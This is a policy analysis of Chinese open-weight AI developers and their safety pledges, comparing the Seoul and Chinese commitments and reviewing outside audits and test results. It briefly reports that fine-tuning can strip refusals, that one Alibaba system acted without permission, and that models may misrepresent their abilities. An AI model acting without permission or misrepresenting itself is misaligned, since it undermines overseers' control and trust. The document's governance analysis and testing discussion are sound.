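# Bringing Chinese open-weight AI developers into frontier safety coordination

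## The developers, open weights and what it takes to bind a company

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify, because its developer has published its trained parameters, called weights. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The best of these are months behind US frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier safety coordination is the effort to get the developers of such systems to take common precautions. They would test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and add safeguards or hold the model back if it has them. Western companies and governments built most of the existing arrangements, and most Chinese developers stand outside them. Bringing them in would be politically difficult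 with any technology, and open weights make it harder because a developer cannot undo a release.

### What publication gives away

A large language model is a huge collection of numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the model can predict text, and they end up encoding much of what the model has learned, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The leading US developers keep the numbers for their best models on private servers. Customers type questions into an app, or have their software send them through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the answers. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, filter requests, close accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model.

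Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it outside the developer's app or API, keep all data in house and adapt the model to new uses, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Adapting a model often means fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a hospital's vocabulary, but it can also train it to stop refusing requests. Some of the protection around a commercial model comes from filters that run on the developer's servers and screen questions and answers. 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that DeepSeek does not supply these filters with its weights. The company's new risk policy requires it to test candidates for open release with the filters off.

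Deleting the original file does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Once others have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went, as Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. A senior engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu partly answered this concern by telling them that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. Most people do not own suitable machines, since a model of 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, far more than a home computer can handle. But they can rent the machines from hosting companies, which makes this obstacle weaker.

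The licence attached to the weights gives the developer little control over what others do with them either. Alibaba restricted some versions of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, released in December 2024. Meinhardt and colleagues found that both companies then moved to standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. Open-weight releases still fall short of full open source, which would include enough of the training data and code for outsiders to study how the model was made. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

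### The companies

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish capable models, for quite different reasons. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up founded by Liang Wenfeng, is the best known. It describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence with an open-source approach. It concentrates on a few flagship models, publishes their weights and sells cheap access to them through its own API. It has also begun to raise outside money. In November 2026 Yicai reported on a financing round with 31 backers that would leave Liang in control.

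Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, can afford to offer a wider range of models. Its Qwen team publishes models in many sizes, which bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, but the company kept Qwen 3 Max closed and sold it only through an API. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, and management, which cared more about API revenue. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed. A rule that applies only to published weights would therefore not cover the main models of one of China's largest developers.

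The other three are younger firms. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models and earns its revenue from subscriptions and API sales. MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and raised $619 million, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Z.ai to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

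Chinese developers have commercial reasons to release open weights. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a company short of chips can let foreign hosting firms run its model on their own chips, reaching users it could never serve itself, while still selling its own subscriptions. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said in an interview cited by Cheung and Wang that American customers "just don't accept your API" when the seller is Chinese, so Z.ai has to be open to enter that market at all. These reasons would still apply if Beijing changed its mind about the value of openness, at least as long as the government left the choice to the companies.

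### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers). Investors had assumed that US limits on chip exports would keep Chinese laboratories well behind. R1 came close enough to the leading models that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. R1 was not the best model for every purpose, but Meinhardt and colleagues found that users liked it because it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claiming that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

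R1's larger effect was on other developers. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li said R1 showed the company's leaders that a firm could become famous by opening its model and still earn money from it. Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. On Moonshot's own tests it generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5. Outside rankings partly supported this. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, ranked K3 above Opus 4.8 for text and first for front-end coding, and K3 cost 40% less than Opus. Within days Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop taking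 subscriptions, but it still published the weights on 27 July. Cloutier and colleagues judge K3, unlike R1, capable of much of the coding and agent work that customers pay US companies for. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed it well below the US frontier in hacking skill. K3 showed that a start-up without enough chips to serve its own customers could make a near-frontier model available to everyone, and that the Chinese government would allow it.

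Chinese developers have continued to release models. Brand and Lambert's October round-up, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026), includes DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared on 4 December alongside news that Alibaba had openly released Qwen4-35B-A3B and that MiniMax had launched its flagship M4.

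### Adoption, lag and computing power

Nobody has a full count of who uses Chinese open-weight models, because a company running one on its own machines need not tell anyone. Partial counts suggest that they are widely used. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, against 15.8% for US developers. Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivative models on the site in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. By March 2026 Qwen alone had more than 100,000 derivatives, according to Luong. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight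 models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

Estimates of how far the Chinese models lag run from two months to a year, and much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. The most careful public measurement of a single model comes from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

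pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty thus succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated capability and difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. The US model closest in capability to DeepSeek's V4 was OpenAI's GPT-5, then about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 appeared to match US models that were only two months old.

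CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but there are good reasons to prefer its figure for this model. It committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public mathematics contest, but scored 44% and 78% respectively on CAISI's private software test. These results also show why comparing raw scores can make the weaker model look better than it is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, based on Stanford University's AI Index, but a small difference in score can represent many months of work once the leading models are near the top of the scale.

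Averages over many models give a shorter lag for the recent past. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Since 2023, it estimates, Chinese models have been seven months behind US ones, with a range of four to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures. It measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as an open one. At release, R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the leading open model and was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

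People in the industry disagree just as much. After K3 came out, Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Arena, cut his estimate of the gap from between six and nine months to perhaps two or three. An unnamed Anthropic executive had said that same week that Claude was six to 12 months ahead. Both remarks appear in 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese digest of American reporting. The gap may not keep shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could reach nine months. Three to eight months seems a fair summary, though all these measurements leave out models that US laboratories have not released.

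When a US developer discovers that its newest model can do something dangerous, the lag is roughly how much warning there is before anyone can download a model of similar general ability. It is only a rough guide for any particular dangerous ability, as K3's weaker hacking results suggest.

The gap in computing power is much greater. According to Cheung and Wang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of the computing power of the United States and was two years behind as a result. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap in both performance and computing power might not have narrowed at all. Estimated spending is also much higher in the United States. Four US technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while Luong cites estimates of under $40 billion for China's main cloud providers and $98 billion for the country as a whole.

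Chinese developers are two years behind in hardware but only months behind in capability, partly because their models are designed efficiently. Many use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only a fraction of the model works on each piece of text. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, for example, had a trillion parameters and used 32 billion at a time. The House committee attributes much of the apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Domestic chips may also ease the hardware shortage. DeepSeek now serves large volumes of V4.1 Flash traffic on Huawei's processors, and *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) quotes a Chinese analyst who expects such moves to free the best chips for developing new frontier models.

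### What binding would mean

Binding a company means giving it a reason to keep a promise even when it would gain by breaking it. Norms, technical standards and agreements do this in different ways, but discussions of AI governance often conflate them.

A norm is a shared expectation about how a responsible developer behaves. Nobody signs it, but a company that ignores it damages its reputation. Chinese AI already has one fairly strong norm, which favours open release, as Zhipu and Baidu showed when they switched to it. A technical standard is a written specification of how to do something, such as which tests to run and what to record. Companies may follow it by choice, or because a customer or a law requires them to. A testing standard can leave open whether a developer may release a model that does badly. An agreement names its parties and states what each of them owes. It has legal force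 if it is a treaty or contract, but not if it is a joint declaration. Company pledges fall between norms and agreements. They have signatories and terms, but usually nobody can demand that the company keep them.

The value of a commitment, whatever its form, depends on whom it binds, what it requires, who can check compliance and what happens after a breach. Open weights affect all four. A promise by DeepSeek does not bind Moonshot, let alone the makers of 100,000 derivatives. The promise has to cover what a developer does before publication, such as testing, withholding weights or staged release (offering the model first through a controlled service and publishing the weights later), because the developer has little control afterwards. Checking is in one respect easier than with closed models, since CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 on machines of its own choosing without depending on DeepSeek's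 service. But it could do so only once the weights were out, and downloading a model does not reveal which tests the developer ran beforehand or what it has not released. A penalty for a breach can deter a developer from committing another, but it cannot recall weights that are already published.

DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 commits the company to withhold the weights of its most capable models unless documented evidence shows a sufficient margin of safety, TechNode reports. A committee of DeepSeek's own managers and staff must approve any such release, with outside experts invited when necessary. If the risk is unacceptable, it is up to DeepSeek itself to stop the release. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

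## The safety pledges Chinese companies have signed

DeepSeek wrote its own risk policy and can change it without consulting anyone. Most of China's large developers have signed at least one of two joint pledges that predate that policy. In May 2024 Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined 15 companies from other countries in making the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Chinese AI Safety Commitments. The two pledges have much in common, but only the Seoul pledge includes a promise to stop if a model turns out to be too dangerous, and only three Chinese companies have signed it.

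### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain and South Korea hosted it, and 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed safety pledges on the opening day, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

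Each company mainly promised to publish a frontier safety framework, its plan for dealing with severe risks from its models, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes what belongs in such a plan. A company has to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It also has to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that it would find intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them. For example, a threshold might be that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

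Signatories also agreed to tell the public how they were doing this, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies, including the government of the country where they are headquartered. Zhipu would therefore report to the Chinese government, and the two governments that hosted the summit would have no particular claim to its test results.

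The commitments contain no rule about publishing weights, and mention weights only to say that companies should protect proprietary and unreleased ones. Publishing weights presumably counts as deploying a model, so the promise not to deploy would cover it. Companies that publish weights did not treat this as an obstacle. Meta praised open models in its statement for the summit, and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates, said it was committed to open-sourcing its own.

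The definition of frontier AI leaves a bigger gap for Chinese companies. The commitments apply only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this excludes a model three months behind the best American one, and therefore most of the models the Chinese signatories have released. Zhipu presumably did not sign with that in mind, but a company that wanted to avoid the commitments could argue that its models fall outside the definition.

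Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic AI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed in late 2025, according to a table from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Moonshot had not signed either.

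The organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, Singer reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Singer suggests that ideas last longer in Chinese policy if people can trace them to Chinese roots, and that Beijing therefore tends to launch its own version of an international effort before joining it. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. Singer also thinks red lines may look too restrictive to a government that wants AI to lift the economy and worries about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Singer offers this second point to explain the wording of the later Chinese pledge, but it would equally explain reluctance to sign in Seoul.

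These reasons are inferences, which the companies have not stated themselves, and they fit some companies better than others. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments seven months before any Chinese version existed. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments also signed the Chinese pledge, so Beijing evidently did not make companies choose between the two.

### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments, clause by clause

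The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the Chinese pledge. It issued the pledge through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that the same ministry guides. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which helps explain why the pledge covers dangerous models as well as passwords and servers.

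Under the first commitment, a company names someone responsible for AI safety and sets up a specialised team to assess risks. It defines "realistic" risk baselines and manages risk from development to deployment. It also adopts "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", but the pledge does not explain which measures are appropriate or mention open release anywhere else. A company could treat its baseline as a threshold in the Seoul sense, but the pledge does not require it to publish the baseline or stop when a model crosses it.

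The second commitment is to have experts red-team models (attack them to find weaknesses) before releasing or updating them. For large models, companies should prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, as well as performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where ordinary customers use AI. A developer could test thoroughly for bad medical advice and keep this promise without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid.

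The third and fourth commitments cover data and infrastructure. Companies promise to detect poisoning, which is tampering with training data to corrupt what a model learns. They also promise to encrypt the data they handle, control who can see it, run regular simulated break-ins and prepare for emergencies. The pledge is more detailed on these points than the Seoul commitments. Good security also makes a model's weights harder to steal, but this matters little if the company is about to publish them.

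The fifth commitment is to disclose how companies govern safety and to tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it may carry, for instance in its documentation or service agreement. The sixth is to research frontier risks and share the findings. It mentions bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in robots. The last of these is the pledge's closest reference to loss of control, and the pledge commits companies only to studying the problem.

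The 17 original signatories range from start-ups to state-owned telecoms groups:

- the large technology companies Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, with ByteDance represented by its cloud arm, Volcano Engine
- the model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- the older AI and security firms SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm and 360
- China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

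Moonshot is the most important absentee, because its Kimi models later became the strongest open-weight models in the world. The start-ups Baichuan and ModelBest are also missing. Their absence does not seem to be due to a lack of concern. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, reports that at a Beijing conference in June 2024, Moonshot's chief executive raised the possibility of a model having its own intentions, and Baichuan's compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs. Moonshot may have joined since, as CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), counts 22 signatories by January 2026 but does not name the five newcomers.

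### Where the two pledges differ

| | Seoul commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese signatories | Zhipu, then MiniMax and 01.AI | 17 at first, 22 by January 2026 |
| Main concern | Severe risks from frontier models | Reliability, data and infrastructure, with research on frontier risks |
| Thresholds | Companies define intolerable risk and explain how they chose the level | Companies set "realistic" baselines and need not publish them |
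| Halting development | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No such promise |
| Open-weight release | No separate rule, though the promise not to deploy presumably applies | "Appropriate safety measures", left undefined |
| Testing | Before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | Red-teaming before a release or update |
| Disclosure | A published safety framework, due by February 2025 | Safety measures and the model's limits and risks, with no deadline |
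| Role of government | Companies share unpublished details with their home government as appropriate | No specific duty to report |

Singer read the Chinese pledge as a sign of convergence, pointing to passages that sometimes match the Seoul text word for word. That reading is fair for ordinary good practice, since companies on both lists promise to test models, describe their limits and put someone in charge of safety. Singer also noted that the Chinese commitments, unlike the Seoul ones, are not built around red lines.

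For open weights, that difference matters more than the similarities. Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it is very good at hacking, says so in the documentation and publishes the weights with a few safety measures that it considers appropriate. A Seoul signatory would have broken its commitments if the model had crossed its threshold, but it would be hard to show that a signatory of the Chinese pledge had violated that pledge.

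CAICT describes the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release. That may be shorthand, but it omits the thresholds and the promise to stop, both of which the Chinese pledge also lacks.

### The July 2025 disclosures

The Chinese pledge set no deadline for companies to show results, as Concordia AI noted at the time. In July 2025, seven months after the first signing, 18 companies nevertheless described to CAICT how they were putting the commitments into practice. CAICT put 43 of their practices on a public website, including the structure of safety teams, plans for managing risk, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and arrangements for emergencies.

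CAICT's report does not name the 18 companies. DeepSeek's defenders count it among them, and this is likely given the numbers. If only signatories took part and none had withdrawn, at least 13 of the original 17 took part, because at most five companies had joined since. The disclosures were rather thin, averaging 2.4 practices per company for a pledge with six parts, but CAICT calls the 43 practices it lists "typical", so it may have left others out.

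CAICT's examples of company rules include Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property, and China Mobile's internal guidelines on AI risks. For rules on frontier risks, it cites OpenAI's framework, which covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Perhaps no Chinese signatory had published anything similar that CAICT could use.

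Nobody outside the companies has publicly checked the disclosures. CAICT proposes that the industry could use controlled tests and third parties to verify them. CAICT already has some of the means to do this. It runs the AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items, and the 2025 version added a section on frontier risks. Concordia AI found that the earlier tests dealt mostly with content security, which covers what a model is allowed to say. CAICT is also close to the companies it would be checking, and thanks Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for helping with its report.

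Open release gets little attention in this follow-up. CAICT accepts that simple safeguards at the service provider's end are hard to apply to open models, because harm can arise anywhere along a long chain of developers and users. It launched a separate initiative on open-source model safety with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a United Nations agency at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025. City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists the initiative's four principles as setting safety standards, securing infrastructure, encouraging responsible use and promoting international collaboration, none of which covers when a developer should withhold a model's weights.

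### Did DeepSeek decline to renew?

On 26 July 2025, also at WAIC, CAICT's head Yu Xiaohui presented a revised pledge alongside representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state research centre. CnAISDA, a network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, hosted the session. The Chinese security news site Secrss reprinted CAICT's announcement as *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), which includes the full text of the pledge in Chinese and English.

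Most of the wording is the same as in 2024. A new seventh commitment promises international cooperation, and the sixth now includes preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank told the same session that AI could help people to misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but the new text mentions none of these dangers. The sixth commitment of 2024 also covered "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. This was the pledge's only reference to systems that people cannot control, and the 2025 version omits it.

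AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the event as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. That would be an important reversal, because DeepSeek had signed the original pledge in December 2024, before R1 made it famous. The reply is that there was no second signing. On this account, companies had not signed the framework because it was only the industry alliance's plan for follow-up work, and DeepSeek had reported on its progress under the original pledge that same month.

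CAICT's announcement supports the reply on the main point. It lists no company signatures, and its opening lines present the framework as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, which are research institutions. But the text is a set of promises in the first person plural, most of them carried over from 2024, so "work plan" is not an accurate description. CAICT added that it would work with "signatory companies" to carry out the promises, which could mean the companies that signed the first version or others that had accepted the second.

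CAICT's January 2026 report counts signatories only for the 2024 pledge. Without a list of companies that signed in 2025, there is no good evidence that DeepSeek refused the additions, and no evidence that it accepted them.

There does not seem to have been another round of pledges in 2026. The industry ministry backed an action plan on AI ethics at that year's WAIC, but Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes it as a call to countries rather than companies.

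### How far the pledges bind

If Volcano Engine's signature counts for ByteDance, Moonshot is the only one of the six leading Chinese developers missing from both published lists of signatories. Neither pledge covers other people who modify or host the signatories' models.

The companies' commitments differ depending on which pledges they signed. Z.ai and MiniMax have promised to halt development if they cannot make a model safe enough. DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed pledges only to test their models, manage the risks and disclose what they do. DeepSeek has also promised on its own to withhold unsafe weights, which goes further than anything it has signed with others.

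The simplest of the Seoul promises is to publish a framework, and anyone can check whether a company has done so. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists these frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes none from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Five of the 17 non-Chinese signatories, including France's Mistral, had therefore not published one either, although IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. The Chinese companies had a local example to follow from July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks, as AI Frontiers reports.

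Zhipu (Z.ai), however, said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had published its framework and was implementing it. The institute repeated this in its table later that year. But by July 2026, the institute had concluded in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published frameworks. Zhipu may have meant an internal document, or something that METR would not count.

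Zhipu's other answers suggest that some work was going on privately. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had a written policy of notifying regulators if tests showed that a model exceeded its limit for unacceptable risk. Neither OpenAI nor xAI claimed to have such a policy. Zhipu said that information about its safety teams was confidential. If its answers are true, the company may be doing part of what it promised in Seoul, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

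Publishing a framework does not always make a company's promises checkable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all 12 published frameworks and found many promises too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would still score only 54%, three times the current median. CAICT is the obvious body to check compliance with the Chinese pledge, but so far it has mainly collected the companies' self-reports.

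Neither text includes any penalty. The three Chinese companies that missed the Seoul deadline received some criticism, but METR still counts them as signatories. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said at the time that regulation would have to accompany them.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a red line, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This weakens Western criticism of Chinese companies' pledges. If Western governments asked a Chinese company to adopt the Seoul promise, it could fairly object to being held to a stricter version than the companies that made it first.

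The Chinese pledge is more likely to gain legal force. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge of self-discipline. Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. CAICT is now leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risks. If regulators turned the 2024 commitments into rules, they could punish a company for skipping its tests. The regulators would themselves have to write the thresholds and the duty to stop.

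## What tests and audits show about the developers' conduct

Nobody officially checks whether Chinese developers keep their pledges, so most of the evidence on their conduct comes from outsiders who grade the companies' disclosures or test their finished models. Both groups find serious weaknesses. The companies publish very little about dangerous capabilities, and their models often comply with harmful requests. In the second half of 2026, however, some of the companies began to take precautions, mostly over their models' hacking ability.

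### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies, including Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, then graded the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

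| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

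Anthropic came first with only a C+. All three Chinese companies scored higher than France's Mistral, and two scored higher than xAI, which got 0.65. But American companies took the top four places, and the best Chinese score was a third of Anthropic's.

The Chinese companies lost most of their marks for things they had not published. None had a safety framework, though Z.ai and Alibaba got a little credit in that area for having dedicated safety teams and for signing pledges that one reviewer dismissed as generic. Reviewers also found little or nothing from the Chinese companies to grade under risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited Z.ai with sharing more about how it assessed risks, although reviewers still found such disclosures inadequate. Since then,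 Z.ai's overall grade has fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F.

The institute criticized Chinese companies for leaving existential safety to the government, calling this "complete passivity" for developers of such advanced systems. None of the three companies had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade Z.ai and DeepSeek on whistleblowing because nobody had reported retaliation against employees at either company.

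Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both got a C- and Meta got a D-. This area depends more than the others on how models behave in tests and in use. Alibaba's models did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers had expected, and the company was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Reviewers also thought Alibaba had properly handled an incident in which one of its systems acted without permission.

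### What the grades may miss

Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba and DeepSeek among the four companies that did not respond. They missed a chance to supply evidence and also lost credit for information sharing, because answering the survey was one of the ten indicators in that category. Three of the others are whether a company reports to the G7, whether it has signed the European Union's code of practice, and whether it has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Chinese companies have less reason than Western ones to do the first two. But this disadvantage explains little of the gap in overall scores. If reviewers had given Z.ai a B for information sharing instead of a D, its overall score would have risen only to about 1.2, still below Meta's 1.32.

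Regulation is a more serious complication, because Chinese companies may be required to test models and report to the authorities without having to publish anything. To allow for this, the institute gave reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules in each area, and it acknowledged that a fair comparison was difficult. It concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than their own leadership, so the rules seem to have raised their scores. According to the same summary, no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks. Unpublished filings therefore probably do not contain the missing tests for biological or cyber dangers, unless a company chose to run them.

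Reviewers worked from evidence that the institute's staff had compiled. The staff could have missed documents available only in Chinese, possibly including the 43 practices on CAICT's website. Axios notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk. That advocacy may explain why existential safety counts for a sixth of the total.

One indicator measures whether a developer prevents people from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. A company that publishes its weights can hardly score well on this, but that seems fair, because the removal of safeguards is a real danger.

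The index does not grade Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance, and Moonshot is the biggest omission. The institute chose companies partly from a leaderboard of 11 April 2026, before Moonshot's Kimi K3 existed. The index's evidence also predates every company measure described later in this section. It is good evidence that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed little up to June 2026, but weaker evidence that they did little.

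### Chinese tests of Chinese models

Concordia AI avoids the disclosure problem by testing models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, tracks 15 Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It scores what models can do and how safely they behave, such as how often they refuse harmful requests. It also tests honesty, because a model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions would be harder to control. It uses these scores to calculate a risk index for each area.

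In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemistry. Among Chinese developers, the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in every area except loss of control, while the biology index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. The indices for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models stayed low throughout. Safeguards were poor across the industry. In one biological test, only 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests.

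Concordia also found that open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones, although they scored notably lower in biology. This comparison somewhat overstates the safety of open models, because users can remove refusals by fine-tuning.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform at WAIC, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the jump may come from changes to the platform. But a model that refuses more often can still become more dangerous if its abilities grow faster than its safeguards improve.

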